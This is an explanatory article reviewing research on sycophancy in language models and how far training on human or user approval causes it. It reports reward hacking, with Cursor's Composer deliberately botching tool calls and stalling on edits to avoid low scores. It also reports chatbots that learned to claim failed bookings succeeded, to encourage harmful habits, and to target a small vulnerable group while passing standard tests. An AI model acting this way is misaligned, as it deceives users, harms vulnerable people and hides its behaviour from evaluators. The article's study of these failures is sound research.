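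Keeping an edit is probably a better sign of quality than a thumbs-up, because a programmer can run the code and has to work with it afterwards. Jackson and colleagues argue that this makes real users hard to fool, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. That condition is hard to meet. Cursor at first threw out any example in which the model had tried to use a tool, such as a command for reading a file, and got the format wrong. Composer learned to make that mistake deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

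Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the problem because Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward again. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions, because users rarely responded to a question with a heart.

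## Experiments on what training for approval teaches a model

The company reports describe chatbots that picked up habits users had rewarded, but outsiders can't rerun those trials. Academic and company researchers have looked for the cause more directly by studying what raters prefer and testing models at different points in their training. Raters sometimes reward agreeable wrong answers, and training can make models more likely to give them. But studies from late 2026 found that much sycophancy is present before models are trained on approval.

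### What raters reward

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured more truthful answers.

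A second test compared corrections of 266 common misconceptions with persuasive answers that agreed with them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had not asked the questions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably reflect ignorance more than a preference for flattery.

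People may judge an answer differently when it is about them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the last one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a chatbot that tended to affirm what they had done or one that did not. The affirming chatbot left people about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated affirming answers as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

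A less gushing tone would probably not help. In another experiment, participants imagined themselves in disputes where most Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Affirming answers affected them in much the same way whether the style was warm or machine-like. But Myra Cheng and colleagues collected ratings straight after the conversation, before anyone could find out how the advice worked. They also didn't train a model on the ratings, so the experiments show what people reward but not what a model would learn from those ratings.

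### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias in the reward becomes a bias in the model. They analysed an idealised form of RLHF, in which training raises the reward as far as it can without moving the model too far from its starting point. The probability of each answer *y* after training is then

$$
\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}
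$$

Here *π*<sub>old</sub>(*y*) is the answer's probability before training, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* sets how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the model agrees with it 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the standard formula for reward models, raters would choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Gentle training (*β* = 1) raises the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 41%, and harder training (*β* = 4) raises it to 76%. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often. But training only multiplies the probabilities of answers the model might already give, so a model that never agreed with the false belief would not start.

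The average reward can be misleading. Suppose that every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth is charming enough to have a reward of 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.3, and training with *β* = 0.5 reduces agreement from 30% to 26%. Stronger training, with *β* = 2, raises agreement to 71% because it favours the few answers with the highest rewards. A developer who checked the model only after light training would wrongly conclude that training on this reward makes the model agree less.

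Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so a reward model's overall effect on sycophancy depends on what users ask.

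### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play a chatbot's users, because repeatedly training a chatbot on real people's ratings until it misleads them would be expensive and might be unethical. They started with a version of Llama 3 that had been through safety training. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings.

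In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do.

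Not everyone would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers also tested a version in which only 2% of users did. Background details in the conversations suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the 2% were not described as gullible, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them from other users.

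This kind of behaviour is hard to catch. If a chatbot misleads all of the vulnerable 2% of users and nobody else, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. Paid raters are safer in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to them.

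The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful answers. The results therefore show what training on such ratings can do to a model, but not how many real people would give them. The experiment is still relevant to real chatbots, because in Anthropic's study of rated conversations, people gave Claude above-average ratings when it had apparently led them to false beliefs.

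### When nobody can check the answer

A widely cited experiment with human judges seemed to show that ordinary RLHF has a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. In one version, the reward model was trained on general human preferences. After training, the share of answers that human judges approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the answers were hardly any more accurate. The judges, who had three minutes for each question, accepted 70% of wrong answers, up from 47%. In a programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in accuracy.

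But a later reanalysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't check answers. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore learn to sound right even though it could hardly have learned to answer correctly.

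In the reanalysis, researchers repeated one of the experiments with the full stories and a newer model, which they had reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

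The original result is therefore weak evidence that RLHF normally teaches models to mislead people. The reanalysis suggests that approval can teach accuracy when the people giving it have the information to check the answers. Many chatbot users don't, because they ask about things they don't know. The critics accept that training on users' reactions has misled people in practice, but they distinguish it from training on paid raters' judgements. One of them, Micah Carroll, also worked on the simulated-thumbs experiment.

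### Sycophancy before preference training

If approval were the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic when training on preferences begins. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then trains it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes after both stages and uses comparisons between better and worse answers.

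Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose makers had released a copy from each stage. They used three tests. The first counts how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, the second how often it agrees with a user's stated opinion, and the third how often it flatters or spares the user when giving advice. The scores, in percent, were as follows:

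| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
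| Flatters or spares the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, and the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. By contrast, scores on the advice test rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of fine-tuning. OLMo 3's score for agreeing with opinions rose most in its last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check and doesn't use human approval.

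Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do. They also found a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. Fine-tuning examples triggered it about as strongly as preference examples did, and were 7 to 43 times as numerous.

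The researchers acknowledge an important gap in the study. More capable models that had already had preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so human approval could have shaped what the small models imitated. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data also triggered the sycophancy pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so the data pushed towards sycophancy even where the test scores did not rise.

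### Two kinds of giving in

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy because they measure different behaviours. A user can suggest a wrong answer while asking the question, or object after the model has answered. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to test both situations on 13 versions of open models from five families.

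For suggestions made with the question, they measured the model's lead, meaning how far its own answer was ahead of the suggested one, before and after adding the suggestion. The lead is a difference in log-probability:

$$
\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})
$$

A suggestion's push is how much it reduces the lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

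Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion has a push of 1.5, so the model switches. After further training, the lead is 4 and the same suggestion has a push of 2.5. The model now keeps its answer, even though the suggestion influences it more than before. A test that only counts changed answers would make the model look less sycophantic. This could happen in practice, because training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty.

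Claims in the question already shifted the answers of base models, and a professor's claim shifted them more than an unreliable stranger's. The researchers compared pairs of such suggestions in each base model and its final version, and in 196 of 200 comparisons the same suggestion had the larger effect in both. This deference seems to come from predicting human text, in which professors are usually more reliable than strangers.

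The tendency to give in to an objection developed differently. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. The final models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This change had begun by the end of fine-tuning. Preference training then made models in the Tülu 3 family less likely to give in, but in the OLMo 2 family each stage made them more likely to do so.

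Base models often gave up correct answers in the table above, but that test used objections that became more elaborate, eventually adding reasons and citations. Such an objection is also a new claim, and base models defer to claims. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection with no argument. They also looked only at the letter of the chosen answer, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length before replying. Other 2026 studies that they cite disagree about which stage of training is responsible, and one found that giving in to similar challenges grew mainly during preference training.

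### When agreement is a fault

Some tests count agreement with the user as sycophancy without checking whether the user is right. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. In the advice test that Yang and colleagues used, validating the user's feelings counts towards the sycophancy score, even if the user is grieving and has asked for comfort. Part of the large rise in that score during fine-tuning may therefore reflect a model learning to sound like a considerate assistant.

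In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this method to three datasets of human choices. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had analysed, contains choices by paid workers. Chatbot Arena comes from a site where people vote on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators from five countries.

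The gap in this table is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable answer | Answers equally agreeable | Chose the less agreeable answer | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
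| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, because the overall preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That is a fair description of two of the datasets. In the third, Chatbot Arena, which most resembles a thumbs-up button, voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral and personal claims that were wrong. Myra Cheng and colleagues also found that people reward flattery in disputes of this kind.

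A preference for warranted agreement can also teach a reward model to favour unwarranted agreement. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users make a correct claim, and raters choose the agreeing answer for 60% of them. The other 100 users are wrong, and raters choose the correction for 60% of them. The raters usually chose well in both groups, but the agreeing answer still won 58% of the time overall. A reward model that can detect agreement but can't tell which users are right will therefore learn to reward agreement with everyone, including the 100 users who are wrong. Nobody has yet tested how much this matters in practice, because the Meta researchers analysed the choices without training a model on them.

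### What is left of the claim that approval is the cause

Training for approval is not the only cause of sycophancy, and in the open models it doesn't seem to be the main direct one. Base models already defer to claims in a question, and fine-tuning on examples makes models much more validating. A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The change to ChatGPT's memory may therefore have contributed to the flattery in the April 2025 update.

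Approval can still make a model more sycophantic if the people giving it favour agreement, can't check the answer, or don't notice that it has harmed them, and if the developer trains hard enough on their ratings. The late-2026 studies don't contradict this narrower claim, because none of them trained a model on reactions from its own users. Preference training may have had only a small effect on the open models because their preference data was fairly good, or because the models were already so agreeable that they could hardly become more so.

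Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who rates an answer also asked the question, since someone who holds a misconception is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it. The high figure for wrong moral claims on Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the comparison with the other datasets can't establish it because they also differ in their questions, instructions and raters.

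Meta's trial of heart reactions doesn't show how much approval contributes to sycophancy, because it did not measure agreement with false claims. A developer could settle the question by training three copies of one fine-tuned model, the first on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the second on choices by independent raters, and the third on choices by raters who had checked the facts. Comparing how often the copies agree with users' false claims would show how much each kind of approval contributes.

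### Corrections that researchers have tested

The most direct correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the first example above, where agreeing answers had a reward 0.5 too high, the penalty is 0.5. They didn't test this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic.

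This correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, and a model may learn to give agreeable answers that the detector misses. The smallest penalty also only returns the model to its starting point, so in the example it would still agree with the false belief 30% of the time. If most sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training, as the results from open models suggest, preventing an increase will leave most of it in place.

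Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. They used the scores to choose among answers from a model they had told to be sycophantic. The chosen answers were somewhat more truthful than those chosen without the request. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one did much better. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of its choices were still sycophantic, compared with about 75% for the ordinary reward model. Each choice was from 4,096 candidates, so for about a quarter of these misconceptions, the model had apparently produced no truthful answer for any judge to choose.

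Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge, whose instructions then affect what the model learns. In another part of the Meta study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that followed different written criteria. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because these seemed likely to favour agreement. Models whose judges emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. Judges that favoured the opposite values produced the lowest rate, 36.9%, but this was only about one percentage point below neutral. Supportiveness made the largest difference, perhaps because its criteria penalised answers that challenged the user.

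Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards against the harm that training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had caused. In the first, a separate language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, even if the user had given a thumbs-up. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter detected less reliably.

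The second safeguard was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harmful behaviour. They did improve its scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the chatbot was safer.
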